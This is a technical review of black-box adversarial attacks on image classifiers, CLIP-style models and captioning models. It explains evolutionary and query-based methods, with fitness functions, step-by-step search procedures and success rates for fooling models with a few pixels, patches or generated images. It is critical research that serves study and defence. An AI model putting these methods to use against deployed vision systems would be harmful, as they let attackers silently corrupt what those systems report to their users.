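Botocan and colleagues compared these arrangements on four multimodal models (CLIP ViT-B/32, ALIGN, GroupViT and AltCLIP, a CLIP variant with a different text encoder) and two ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-50 and VAN-base). For each model, they took 100 images that it classified correctly and changed 4, 9 or 16 pixels in each. The changed pixels could lie anywhere or had to form a row, a column, one of two diagonals or a square patch. Every attack had a budget of 30,000 queries per image.

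In a targeted attack, the fitness is the target's probability minus the highest probability of any other class. In an untargeted attack, it is the highest wrong probability minus that of the true class. Both turn positive exactly when the attack succeeds. When the target is unlikely, a candidate's rank depends mostly on the leading class's probability. Cutting "dog" from 98% to 90% raises the fitness by 0.08, whereas raising the target a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%, adds only 0.01. A targeted search therefore probably begins much like an untargeted one, by lowering the correct class's probability.

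With 16 pixels, the evolved targeted attacks had roughly these success rates:

| Model | Accuracy before the attack | Scattered pixels | 4 × 4 patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | 54% | About 67% | 74% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 56% | 68% | 50% |
| GroupViT | 32% | Over 55% | 47% |
| AltCLIP | 70% | Just below the patch | Almost 50% |
| ResNet-50 | 81% | At most 45% | Lower than scattered |
| VAN-base | 80% | At most 25% | Lower than scattered |

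Scattered pixels did best on every model except ALIGN and, at 16 pixels only, AltCLIP. Patches generally came second and lines last. On AltCLIP, lines were 10 to 25 points below both scattered pixels and patches.

Untargeted attacks produced much the same ranking but succeeded more often, by about 25 percentage points on ALIGN, 15 on AltCLIP, 10 on CLIP and GroupViT, and 5 on the ordinary classifiers. The evolved patches that fooled ALIGN on 99% of images covered less than 0.02% of the picture.

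The 85% success rate of random patches on ALIGN is the share of images for which at least one of up to 30,000 random patches fooled the model, not the share of patches that did. Even if only one patch in 43,000 fools the model on a given image, 30,000 tries have about a 50% chance of finding one. Random search also did well on GroupViT, where 16 random scattered pixels reached about 47% in targeted attacks. The best evolved patch did about the same, so scattering the pixels helped as much there as evolving the patch.

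With 100 images, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points, so the small lead of patches over scattered pixels on AltCLIP could easily be due to chance. The 18-point lead of scattered pixels on CLIP is more convincing, particularly since both attacks used the same images.

Comparisons between models are weaker, because each model was tested on a different set of images. GroupViT classifies a third of ImageNet photos correctly, and its test images came from that third, which are probably easy ones. Botocan and colleagues conclude that multimodal models are less robust than ordinary classifiers, and suspect that contrastive training is the reason. But their robustness ranking (VAN-base, ResNet-50, AltCLIP, GroupViT, CLIP, ALIGN) nearly follows accuracy if GroupViT is left out. The ordinary classifiers were trained on exactly the 1,000 classes in the test, and may have had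 a larger margin between the right answer and the next one.

The attacks also altered each image after preprocessing, when it was already the size the model expects. This removes differences between preprocessing routines, making the models easier to compare. But the rates therefore apply to an attacker with exact control over the model's input. Shrinking a larger photograph would blend an altered pixel with its neighbours or drop it.

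### Do image tokens explain the results?

CLIP ViT-B/32 encodes images with a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the picture into square tiles and turns each one into a list of numbers called an image token. Its self-attention layers then update every token with a weighted mix of the others. Botocan and colleagues suggest that scattered pixels do well because they corrupt many tokens, while a patch corrupts only a few.

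The numbers make this plausible at first. CLIP's tiles are 32 pixels wide, so a 224 × 224 image has 49 tokens. A random pixel misses a given token with probability 48/49, and 16 random pixels therefore touch 49 × (1 − (48/49)¹⁶), or about 14 tokens on average. A 4 × 4 patch lies wholly inside one token in 84% of its positions. AltCLIP has smaller tiles, 14 pixels wide, which gives 256 tokens. The average number of tokens that 16 pixels touch, for random positions, is:

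| Arrangement | CLIP ViT-B/32 | AltCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 13.8 | 15.5 |
| Diagonal | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Row or column | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 4 × 4 patch | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Patches came second on CLIP, although they touch the fewest tokens and would have come last if the number of tokens decided the outcome. Botocan and colleagues explain this by saying that a patch puts more change into a single token than a line does. Spreading the change over more tokens and concentrating it in one may both help, but an explanation that allows for both can fit almost any ranking.

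AltCLIP poses a further problem because scattered pixels touch slightly more tokens there than on CLIP, yet their advantage disappears at 16 pixels. One possible reason is that a patch concentrates its changes more on AltCLIP, where a 4 × 4 patch fills 8% of a tile, compared with only 1.6% on CLIP. The search might also be responsible, since 16 free positions are hard to evolve together. The evidence doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and the experiment didn't measure how many tokens the winning perturbations touched.

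The results on the two ordinary classifiers are the clearest evidence against the token explanation. Both classifiers are convolutional networks, which slide small windows of weights (kernels) across the image and have no tokens, yet scattered pixels were the best attack on both. ALIGN's image encoder is also convolutional, and Botocan and colleagues argue that a patch does so well on it because it can fill a whole 3 × 3 kernel. They point out that targeted success rose from 58% with 2 × 2 patches to 71% with 3 × 3 patches, but only to 74% with 4 × 4 patches. This is weak evidence, since it comes from 100 images and one convolutional multimodal model. The classifier results also undermine the kernel explanation, because if convolution alone made patches effective, they should have beaten scattered pixels on ResNet-50 as well.

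White-box experiments have tested the role of tokens more directly, though with larger patches. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) trained a small transformer, DeiT-small, and a ResNet-50 with the same settings. Changing one 16 × 16 tile by any amount fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of images and ResNet-50 on 30.6%. With two tiles, the rates were 95.4% and 59.3%. Their attention maps suggest that an adversarial tile draws attention to itself, so one corrupted token can influence the rest. *Patch-Fool* (2022) also attacks a single tile, targeting self-attention, and reports that transformers aren't always more robust than convolutional networks.

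Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, compared 16 × 16 patches that exactly cover one token with patches that straddle four. Both kinds fooled DeiT-S on every image, but the aligned patches raised the loss much more, contrary to the spreading argument. On XCiT-S, a transformer that also contains convolutions, straddling patches did slightly better, leaving 4.9% of images correctly classified compared with 6.7% for aligned ones. Croce and Hein also searched for the most damaging position, and their attack left ResNet-50 with under 2% accuracy. The gap Gu and colleagues found between the two architectures may therefore depend partly on the strength of the attack.

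Croce and Hein found that changing 100 scattered pixels had a larger effect on ResNet-50, which doesn't use tokens, than on DeiT-S, which does. Accuracy fell to 5.7% for ResNet-50 and 24.5% for DeiT-S. Both models had been trained to resist L∞ attacks, which may have changed how they respond to sparse attacks, so the result doesn't transfer directly to CLIP.

Differences in patch size may explain why some of these findings disagree. *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that transformers are less robust than ResNets when the attacked block matches the token size, but about equally robust when it is smaller. A 4 × 4 patch is far smaller than a CLIP tile, so Botocan and colleagues may have used patches too small to expose this weakness.

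### What a fixed mask costs

Evolutionary attacks choose positions and colours together, which makes it hard to tell how much restricting the positions weakens an attack. Hu, Han and colleagues isolate this effect in a white-box test on OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, a retrained version of CLIP. Both of their attacks change 1,532 pixels, or 1.04% of a 384 × 384 image, with the same loss, L∞ limit and 100 gradient steps. One attack has to use the pixels in the X, while the other uses those where the loss gradient on the original image is largest.

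The free choice succeeded in 94.4% of targeted attacks and the X in 83.4%, a gap of 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.8 to 14.4). This gap probably underestimates how much the fixed mask weakens the attack, because the attacker ranks the pixels only once and the original gradient may not identify the best set. Even so, the attack remained largely effective with an arbitrary shape. Moving the centre of the X or changing its angle made little difference, while making its lines wider or denser helped a great deal. At this size, the number of pixels seems to matter more than their exact location.

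In the abstract, Hu, Han and colleagues call the perturbation imperceptible and describe errors that carry over to captioning and question answering. They are more cautious in the appendix, where the X distorts images less than the free choice does by two measures of visual similarity and more by two others. They do not treat a successful attack as evidence that the perturbation is imperceptible. On 214 images suitable for a joint test, the X changed the encoder's prediction to the target class 177 times, but the captioning model never mentioned the target.

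### Evolving a rectangle from labels alone

A constraint can also make a search possible when the model returns very little information. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack*, attack ordinary image classifiers that return only a label. Their algorithm, DevoPatch, pastes a rectangle from a second photo over the original:

x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ xₜ

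xₜ is a photo that the model already assigns to the target class, and the rectangle has the same position in both photos. The colours come from xₜ, so a candidate is four whole numbers that locate two opposite corners. As in other label-only attacks, the fitness is the size of a successful perturbation, here the rectangle's area. A candidate that doesn't produce the target label counts as infinitely bad.

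The search starts with ten large rectangles that already succeed and shrinks them. To make a new candidate, it takes the smallest rectangle, adds the difference between two others, then shifts each coordinate by −1, 0 or 1 at random. Suppose the smallest rectangle runs from row 60 to 150 and from column 50 to 160, an area of 90 × 110 = 9,900 pixels. The difference between two others might be (4, −5) for the rows and (−3, −2) for the columns, which gives rows 64 to 145 and columns 47 to 158. Random shifts might then produce rows 64 to 144 and columns 48 to 158, an area of 8,800 pixels. If the model still returns the target label, the new rectangle replaces the largest one in the population.

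Unlike most forms of DE, this one uses a scale of exactly 1, because the corners often differ by a single pixel late in the search and a scale of 0.5 could round that difference to zero. Larger scales found smaller rectangles but took longer. With a scale of 4, the average area in untargeted attacks on ResNet-152 fell from 10.0% to 6.9% of the image, while the number of queries rose from about 1,350 to 7,083.

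Chen and colleagues report success on all 1,000 test images for three classifiers. On ResNet-152, the rectangles covered on average 10% of the image in untargeted attacks and 24% in targeted ones. On a transformer and MLP-Mixer, they were somewhat larger, covering about 14% to 15% in untargeted attacks and 26% in targeted ones. These areas are more informative than the perfect success rate, which is nearly guaranteed because the largest possible rectangle replaces the whole image with a photo that the model already puts in the target class.

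The area figures need careful interpretation, because a rectangle covering a quarter of the picture can contain a recognisable part of the target object. The model may then be correctly identifying something in the image. The attention maps that Chen and colleagues present are consistent with this, since they show the model focusing on the pasted region. The query counts, about 1,260 to 1,350 on ResNet-152, include only the queries made until the search first reached its smallest area. An attacker wouldn't know at that point that the search would find no smaller rectangle, and the full budgets were 10,000 and 50,000 queries.

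The competing attacks were disadvantaged because they were built for models that return scores. When given labels converted into artificial scores, a random-search patch attack succeeded on 55% of untargeted ResNet-152 tests and 0.1% of targeted ones. The comparison supports using area as the fitness more than it supports DE.

The label-only counterpart for scattered pixels is SparseEvo, from *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (2022), which evolves binary masks. Chen and colleagues object that this binary encoding can't define contiguous regions. It can in fact describe a rectangle, but it doesn't ensure that the 1s stay together when two masks are combined.

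### Making the number of pixels an objective

A fixed pixel limit gives an attacker no reason to use fewer pixels than it allows. Williams and Li (2023), in *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation*, set a maximum and then try to reduce the perturbation below it. Their attack on ordinary classifiers starts by changing up to 150 pixels of an ImageNet photo. On a scale from 0 to 1, each colour channel can change only by −1, 0 or 1 before clipping, which sends it to its minimum, leaves it the same or sends it to its maximum. So each pixel has 27 possible changes, compared with about 16.8 million possible colours.

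When every change is restricted to −1, 0 or 1, the squared L2 size before clipping equals the number of changed channels. Reducing the L2 size therefore means changing fewer channels, and a pixel no longer counts as changed once the changes to all three of its channels are zero. The L2 size tracks the number of changed pixels less closely than Williams and Li suggest, because a pixel with one changed channel adds as much to the pixel count as a pixel with three.

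The attack ranks any two candidates by these rules:

- If only one fools the model, that one wins.
- If both fool it, the one with the smaller L2 size wins.
- If neither does, the one with the lower loss wins.

Multi-objective search normally keeps a range of compromises, such as a strong attack that changes many pixels and a weaker one that changes few. These rules instead put all candidates in a single order, apart from ties, so the search pursues its two goals one after the other. In targeted attacks on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, the single order succeeded on at least 83% of images, compared with at most 9% for the usual multi-objective ranking. With a population of two, the usual ranking can presumably give one place to a perturbation that changes almost no pixels and doesn't fool the network.

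Williams and Li used up to 5,000 queries per image and fooled ResNet-50 on 97.6% of 1,000 ImageNet images, changing about 131 pixels on average. The published L2 sizes are less reliable, because the reported average is 38.9, while changing 131 pixels completely gives an L2 size of at most 19.8 on the stated scale.

Evolution seems to contribute little to this result. Removing crossover made no difference, as expected with two candidates. Williams and Li added their ranking rules to the random search from *Sparse-RS*, which then succeeded on 96.9% of images with about 134 pixels. Most of the performance seems to come from the restricted colour changes and the ranking, which both attacks share.

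### When a constraint helps the search

Every 4 × 4 patch is also a set of 16 pixels that an unrestricted attacker could have chosen, so with unlimited queries the scattered attack could never do worse than the patch attack. Where patches do better, as they clearly did on ALIGN, the constraint must have helped the search. Successful perturbations seem to be common among patches on that model, since random ones worked so often. But patches are a tiny fraction of all 16-pixel arrangements, so pixels scattered at random almost never form one.

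CLIP shows the opposite pattern. The patch search had fewer numbers to optimise and far fewer positions to consider, yet it succeeded on 50% of images instead of 68%. This is probably because few or no 16-pixel patches produce the chosen class for many images. The result doesn't prove this, since fitness may also be harder to optimise for patches. A white-box attack at every patch position would be a better test. Croce and Hein did something similar for larger patches, optimising one at each of 365 positions before concentrating on the most promising.

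DevoPatch is a cleaner test because the filling can change while the encoding and the algorithm stay the same. Chen and colleagues replaced the second photo with a plain colour, such as white or blue. Untargeted attacks still succeeded on nearly every image, with rectangles of about 14% to 15% instead of 10%. Targeted attacks almost never worked, because a white rectangle can hide the original object but contains nothing that resembles the target, wherever its corners are placed.

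For the same reason, a failed attack under a region constraint is by itself weak evidence that a model is robust. Targeted attacks using 16 evolved scattered pixels failed against VAN-base on at least three quarters of its images. Either few successful 16-pixel perturbations exist for that model, or 30,000 queries weren't enough to find them. Repeating the attack with a much larger query budget would help distinguish these explanations. If the success rate keeps rising, the search was the limit. If it levels off, and a white-box attack under the same constraint does no better, the constraint has probably removed the solutions.

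## Searching when only the output text is visible

With text-only access, an attacker sees abrupt changes in the caption but not the gradual shifts in probability behind them. Suppose a decoder always writes the most likely word, and at one point in the sentence it gives "dog" 60% and "cat" 30%. A perturbation that changes these to 50% and 45% narrows the gap from 30 points to 5, but the caption still contains "dog". A slightly stronger perturbation changes them to 47% and 48%, and the decoder writes "cat" instead. Later words may then change too, because the decoder chooses each word based on the earlier ones.

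A search is still possible, partly because a caption can match some of the target. If the target is "a cat on a chair" and the caption changes from "a dog on a sofa" to "a cat on a sofa", the attacker knows the candidate is closer. A classifier's label either matches the target or doesn't, which is why label-only attacks usually start from an image that already succeeds. DE also helps because a trial replaces its parent even when their scores tie, so the population can keep changing while scores stay flat, until some candidate scores better. These changes aren't directed toward the target, though, and small mutations may never produce such a candidate.

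Models that sample their words at random can also give different captions for the same image. This makes scores noisy, as random input processing did for GenAttack.

### Turning a caption into a number

The oldest measures count shared words. BLEU, from machine translation, measures the share of the caption's words and short word sequences that also occur in a reference sentence, and penalises captions that are too short. BLEU-1 uses single words and BLEU-4 uses sequences of up to four. These measures can give a caption a low score even when its meaning is close to the reference's. "A person on a bicycle" shares only its two "a"s with "a man riding a bike", so its BLEU-1 is 0.4, and the two sentences have no pair of neighbouring words in common. An untargeted attack that lowers BLEU may therefore only have made the model rephrase a correct caption.

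Sentence embeddings handle rephrasing better. The attacker passes both sentences through a text encoder E and takes the cosine similarity:

F(δ) = cos( E(G(x + δ)), E(yₜ) )

G is the captioning model and yₜ is the target sentence. The attacker runs E locally, so each candidate requires only one query to G.

Baia, Poggioni and Cavallaro, in *Black-Box Attacks on Image Activity Prediction and Its Natural Language Explanations*, give examples of sentence-similarity scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Two differently worded sentences about a man with a backpack on a bridge score 0.97. A sentence about a man holding a frisbee in a field scores 0.69 against one of them, although the scenes have little in common. A raw score is therefore hard to interpret without a reference point. To set one, Baia and colleagues asked eleven people to rate pairs of sentences, and chose 0.85 as the threshold for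 similarity.

### Two earlier output-only attacks

In a 2023 paper, Baia and colleagues attacked NLX-GPT, a model that names the activity in a photo and writes a sentence explaining its answer. They tried either to change the predicted activity while keeping the explanation similar, or to do the reverse. For the first goal, a candidate's text score is the similarity between the old and new explanations, or zero if the predicted activity hasn't changed.

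Only two of the five variants are evolutionary. In these, a genetic algorithm chooses a sequence of photo filters, an inner evolution strategy sets their strengths, and a multi-objective ranking balances the text score against the image's similarity to the original. The other three try random colours or filters, up to 1,000 times in the colour version. On 1,829 photos, the evolutionary variants succeeded 43% and 48% of the time at the first goal, and the random ones 51% to 65%. At the second goal, the evolutionary variants succeeded 49% and 52% of the time, and the random ones 67% to 78%. The evolutionary variants had a harder task because they also had to preserve the image, so the experiment doesn't show whether evolutionary search is better or worse than random search. Two of the five variants also use an attention map that NLX-GPT returns with its answer, so they rely on more than the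 output text.

*AICAttack* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2024) applies DE to ordinary captions in an untargeted attack, where a lower BLEU score means higher fitness. It ranks pixels using an attention map from Show-Attend-Tell, a 2015 captioning network, and searches within the top half. It changes 500 pixels when attacking Show-Attend-Tell and 1,000 when attacking BLIP, a newer captioner. Each value in those pixels changes by at most 50 out of 255.

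On COCO photos, BLEU-2 fell by 0.188 on Show-Attend-Tell, from about 0.50, and by 0.104 on BLIP, from about 0.49. Choosing pixels at random lowered BLEU-2 almost as much on Show-Attend-Tell (0.179) but less on BLIP (0.073), although BLIP's BLEU-1 and BLEU-4 scores were nearly the same with either method. The attention map therefore added little, even against the network design that produced it.

Li and colleagues also report that DE beat PGD and particle swarm optimisation. However, PGD used a step size of 8 and the swarm had an L∞ limit of 16, compared with 50 for DE. BLEU has no gradient, and they don't explain what PGD used instead. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because another table lists a BLEU-1 drop of 59 points on Show-Attend-Tell, compared with 12.7 in the main results.

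### Ask, Attend, Attack

Zeng and colleagues presented *Ask, Attend, Attack* at NeurIPS 2024. *AICAttack* had appeared six months before their preprint, and the attack on NLX-GPT earlier still, which undercuts their claim to the first black-box attack on image-to-text models. Their narrower claim, to the first targeted attack that uses only the output text, is easier to defend. The method has three stages, two of which use differential evolution.

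**Ask** looks for target words that the model can be made to produce. The attacker picks a theme, such as "animal", and evolves noisy versions of the photo whose captions fit it. The fitness is close to METEOR, a measure of text similarity that recognises synonyms:

S = (1 − γ·(h/m)^θ) · (α² + 1)·P·R / (α²·P + R)

Here m is the number of caption words that match the theme, P is m divided by the caption's length, R is m divided by the theme's length, and h is the number of unbroken runs the matches form. Zeng and colleagues set α to 1, γ to 0.5 and θ to 3. A seven-word caption with one match to a one-word theme has P = 1/7 and R = 1, so S = 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125.

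In every generation, the attack adds the nouns, verbs and adjectives from the surviving candidates' captions to a dictionary. With a mean perturbation limit of 25, the theme "animal" yielded about 90 words, compared with 51 at a limit of 10. The attacker then writes the target sentence using words from this dictionary.

**Attend** decides how far each pixel value may move. It uses a surrogate classifier, ResNet-50. CLIP's text encoder first finds the ImageNet class c whose description, "a photo of" plus its name, is closest to the target sentence. A method called Grad-CAM then computes how much each position q in the clean photo contributes to that class:

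A(q) = max(0, Σₖ aₖ·Hₖ(q))

Hₖ is the k-th feature map in the surrogate's last convolutional layer, and aₖ is the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map. The result is a heatmap of weights from 0 to 1. This method reduces the target sentence to a single ImageNet class, so a sentence about a man looking at a phone in a mirror might produce a heatmap for "cellular telephone". For one target sentence, several surrogates produced similar heatmaps and similar final results.

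The weights set the range of the starting population. Candidate j begins with pixel values

xⱼ(i) = x(i) + η·rand(−A(i), A(i)), with η = ε / mean(A)

where ε is the limit on the average change. The mean weight is typically between 0.3 and 0.4. At 0.35 and ε = 25, η is about 71, so a value with weight 1 starts within 71 of the original and a value with weight 0.1 within 7. If every value stays in its range, the average change can't exceed ε. A value with weight 0 is the same in all candidates, so DE can never change it, and the heatmap also acts as a mask wherever it is zero.

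Zeng and colleagues argue that this makes the search space much smaller. For two pixel values with an average limit of 25, equal ranges of ±25 cover an area of 50 × 50 = 2,500, while ranges of ±40 and ±10 cover 80 × 20 = 1,600. Over many thousands of values, the ratio between the two volumes becomes enormous. But the number of values to search hardly falls, and a smaller volume helps only if it contains the good perturbations.

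**Attack** evolves the image toward the target sentence. It uses a form of DE called current-to-best, in which each parent moves toward the best candidate:

vⱼ = xⱼ + s·(xₐ − x_b) + s·(x_best − xⱼ)

With s = 0.7 and red values of 100 for the parent, 120 for the best member, and 130 and 110 for two other members, the mutant's red value is 100 + 0.7(120 − 100) + 0.7(130 − 110) = 128. The crossover rate is also 0.7, and the fitness F is the similarity between the candidate's caption and the target.

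The conference version's appendix compares current-to-best with ordinary DE and a genetic algorithm on ViT-GPT2, one of the captioners in the main tests. Current-to-best reached an average F, or CLIP text score, of 0.95 after 46 generations. Ordinary DE reached 0.87 after 57, and the genetic algorithm stopped improving after 15 generations at 0.75. In a test of population size on one target, 10 candidates reached about 0.8, 20 reached about 0.9, and larger populations found an exact match. The main tests used 40 candidates, so 46 generations take roughly 1,900 queries, plus those of the Ask stage.

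### Results on two captioning models

Zeng and colleagues attacked ViT-GPT2, which joins a vision transformer to the language model GPT-2, and Show-Attend-Tell. They used photos from the Flickr30k collection that the models already captioned well. The table compares average CLIP text scores with those of two grey-box rivals:

| | ViT-GPT2, ε = 25 | ViT-GPT2, ε = 15 | Show-Attend-Tell, ε = 25 | Show-Attend-Tell, ε = 15 |
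|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photo | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.646 | 0.646 |
| Best grey-box rival | 0.832 | 0.824 | 0.794 | 0.784 |
| Without chosen target words | 0.795 | 0.768 | 0.754 | 0.749 |
| Without attention weighting | 0.854 | 0.808 | 0.841 | 0.827 |
| Full method | 0.952 | 0.851 | 0.964 | 0.913 |

In the first row, the caption of an unaltered photo already scores about 0.64 against a target it wasn't meant to match, so an attack can add at most about 0.36. On ViT-GPT2 at a limit of 25, the full method gains 87% of that remainder, compared with 53% for the best rival, 59% for the version without attention weighting and 43% for the version without chosen words. At a limit of 15, the full method gains 59% and the rival 51%.

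Attention weighting seems to help here more than it did in *AICAttack*. This method uses attention to set a range for every pixel value, whereas *AICAttack* uses it to select a few hundred pixels. In the version without attention weighting, all ranges shrink by the same proportion, so the total allowed change is comparable.

The published uncertainties are less reliable. The score of 0.952 comes with a standard deviation of 0.29, but scores between 0 and 1 with that mean can't have a standard deviation above about 0.23. The appendix repeats the figure, so it doesn't look like a misprint. At a limit of 15 on ViT-GPT2, the standard deviations are 0.12 for the full method and 0.15 for the rival method. If they describe the ten repeats of the experiment, the lead of 0.027 could easily be due to chance. The lead on Show-Attend-Tell is much clearer.

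### Does it really beat grey-box attacks?

A grey-box attacker also sees the output text and could run Ask, Attend, Attack unchanged, so having less access can't make the best possible attack stronger. At most, the results show that two earlier methods made poor use of their extra access.

The method evolves candidates on the CLIP text score and then reports the same score as a result, so an attack could raise it by exploiting quirks of the encoder without making the caption better match the target. That doesn't seem to explain the lead, because the full method also wins on three measures that its final stage never uses. On ViT-GPT2 at a limit of 25, it scores 0.696 on METEOR against 0.433 for the best rival, 0.658 against 0.411 on BLEU-4, and 0.634 against 0.350 on SPICE, a measure designed for captions. However, average similarities don't measure how often the model produced the target's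 meaning. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (2025) uses several CLIP text encoders and adds a success rate judged by a language model, which is a safer design.

The rival attacks also have a different objective. Both first turn the target sentence into a picture with an image generator, then make the photo's features resemble those of the picture. The picture contains details that the sentence doesn't mention, which the model may describe. In one of the appendix's examples, the target was a man watching television, but the model's caption for the generated picture described a man on a chair beside a fire hydrant, so even a perfect imitation of that picture would fail. Zeng and colleagues call this semantic loss and treat it as a limit on grey-box attacks. But an attacker could generate several pictures, ask the model to caption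 each one, and keep the picture whose caption fits best. The stronger rival also seems to be only partly affected, because Baia and colleagues describe it as having a second stage that uses queries to bring the returned text closer to the target.

The choice of target words is a more serious problem. The Ask stage doesn't improve the search for a given sentence. It selects sentences built from words that the model already produces for noisy versions of the photo. This resembles testing only Carlini and Wagner's easiest wrong class. The appendix gives examples of what happens with other targets:

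| Where the target's words came from | Target | Caption after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| One dictionary | A bird flying through air | A bird flying through the air |
| Two dictionaries | A camera flying through the air | A man holding a camera |
| Right theme, words outside the dictionary | A giraffe eating grass | A person cutting a piece of food |
| Neither theme nor dictionary | A helicopter hovering in the sky | A man holding a knife |

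These are single examples, but the averages show the same pattern. Without chosen words, the method scores below the best grey-box rival on METEOR, BLEU and CLIP, for both models and at both limits, and stays ahead only on SPICE. It is unclear from the main comparison whether the rivals also received targets from the dictionary. If they received the same easy targets, the full method's lead is real but applies only to such targets. If they had to reach arbitrary sentences, the fair comparison is with the version without chosen words, which mostly scores lower than the best rival.

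The perturbations are also large. An average change of 25 is about 10% of the range from 0 to 255, and with typical weights, single values can change by 71. Raising the limit from 15 to 25 also affects the comparison, adding 0.101 to the full method's score on ViT-GPT2 but only 0.008 to the best rival's. The rivals seem to fail mainly because of their target pictures, so a higher limit helps them little, while a search over captions needs larger perturbations to reach the next jump. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the attack fails when the perturbation is too small.

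The evaluation lacks an important baseline, which is to keep the photo from the Ask stage whose caption is closest to the target. That stage produces many noisy photos with their captions, and the target consists of words from those captions. Without this comparison, or one with random local search at the same number of queries, it is hard to tell how much the final evolution adds. The search covers 196,608 values but succeeds with 40 candidates in 46 generations, which suggests that the targets were close to begin with.

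The result is stronger when the two competing attacks don't have the target's encoder. When Zeng and colleagues ran them with CLIP's image encoder instead, the scores on ViT-GPT2 fell to 0.639 and 0.651, about the same as for an unaltered photo. But transfer attacks have improved since then. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports success rates above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, far higher than those of AttackVLM, the stronger of the two competing attacks.

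### Newer models and richer answers

The captioners in these text-only tests date from 2015 to 2022, and more recent evolutionary work has tended to avoid searching on captions alone. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, evolve the nine numbers that describe a coloured triangle in the image. They calculate fitness from the probabilities that CLIP-style models assign to 80 labels. Fitness is higher when the true label has a low probability and the remaining probability is spread over many labels (high entropy). In the digital tests, the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 fell from 93% to 11%.

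Zhao and colleagues then gave the finished images to captioning models, whose answers the search had not used. A language model scored how well the captions still fitted, and the scores fell by about 28% for OpenFlamingo, 21% for BLIP-2 and 15% for LLaVA-1.6. The effect is much weaker than on CLIP. These scores measure how well the attack transfers rather than what a search using the captions themselves could find.

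Other recent attacks on captioning use gradients. Lin and colleagues combine gradients with a population-based search, and *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) assumes full access to the image encoders of several open models.

Some newer services return more than text, which makes evolutionary search easier. In *VisualJevBench*, Zeng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) study Jev, a model that answers questions about images by returning probabilities, a score or a bounding box. Their search uses visible edits instead of added noise. It mutates and recombines the settings of edits such as misleading text, markers around the wrong object and rotations, and discards edits that change the correct answer.

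The search ranks candidates first by how many new questions they make the model get wrong, then by a score computed from the model's answers. For a yes-or-no question, the score is the probability of the wrong answer. For a box, it is 1 minus the overlap between the predicted and correct boxes, which is their shared area divided by the total area they cover. If a candidate reduces the overlap from 0.9 to 0.7, the score rises from 0.1 to 0.3, even if the box still counts as correct.

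Attacks tailored to individual images succeeded on up to 69.6% of the questions that the model had answered correctly before the attack. To guard against chance errors, a candidate had to cause at least two wrong answers in up to three tries. The edits are easy to see, so this rate isn't comparable with rates for small perturbations. Unlike a bare caption, the feedback can be used to rank candidates that haven't yet changed the model's decision.

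## Searching latent codes and patch shapes instead of pixels

An attacker can make a search easier by evolving fewer numbers and using a program to turn them into pixels. The program may be a neural network that expands a short code into a full image, or a routine that draws curves or circles. Each member of the population is a short list of numbers, and the target model receives the image generated from it.

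### The size of the covariance matrix

The length of the list matters most clearly in CMA-ES, because its covariance matrix has one entry for every pair of numbers. A 336 × 336 colour image has 338,688 values, so the full matrix has about 115 billion entries and takes up 918 GB at 8 bytes an entry. A code of 7,056 numbers is 48 times shorter, so its matrix is 48² = 2,304 times smaller and takes up about 0.4 GB.

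A diagonal matrix avoids the memory problem, since for the 336 × 336 image it would hold 338,688 numbers and take up 2.7 MB. Duwe, Münz and Hoos (2026) use one in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, for a label-only attack on image classifiers. But a diagonal matrix treats all pixel values as independent, so the search can't learn that neighbouring values should change together. On ImageNet, their attack makes neighbouring pixels change together by enlarging a coarse grid, as GenAttack does.

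Learning time limits the use of a full covariance matrix more than memory does. By Hansen's rule of thumb, a full matrix for 7,056 numbers needs more than five million generations to adapt, but the best-known attack with a code of that length ran for only 18,000 generations. At the default learning rates, the starting matrix would still have had more than 99% of the weight at the end. Most of the progress therefore probably came from moving the mean and adjusting the step size, and the short code helped mainly because the mean contained fewer numbers to optimize.

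### One image for many captions

*Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023) introduced that attack. The attack evolves a single image that CLIP matches to many different captions, often more strongly than it matches those captions to real photos of what they describe. As with the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues, the evolution doesn't start from a photograph, and people can't recognise anything in the result.

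The fitness is the image's similarity to whichever caption it fits worst:

F(x) = minₖ cₖ(x)

Here cₖ(x) is the cosine similarity between image x and caption k. Suppose one candidate has similarities of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.10 with three captions, and another has 0.28 with each. The uneven candidate has the higher average (0.30 against 0.28), but the even one has the higher minimum (0.28 against 0.10). Scoring by the minimum therefore prevents the search from settling on an image that matches a few captions very well and fails on the rest.

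The candidates are latent codes for an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a short code and reconstruct the image from it. Freiberger and colleagues use only the decoder from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The code for a 336 × 336 image is a 42 × 42 grid with four numbers in each cell, or 7,056 numbers. In each generation, CMA-ES samples about 31 codes, the decoder turns them into images, and CLIP returns each image's similarity to every caption. The attacker runs the decoder locally, so decoding uses no queries. Philip Bontrager and colleagues used the same approach in 2018 to evolve artificial fingerprints that matched many people's real ones.

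The attack is score-based, but it needs raw similarities. Softmax probabilities wouldn't be enough, because they depend only on the differences between similarities and don't change if all of them rise by the same amount. For the same reason, the resulting image mainly threatens image search, where a system compares many images with one caption, rather than classification, where it compares one image with many captions.

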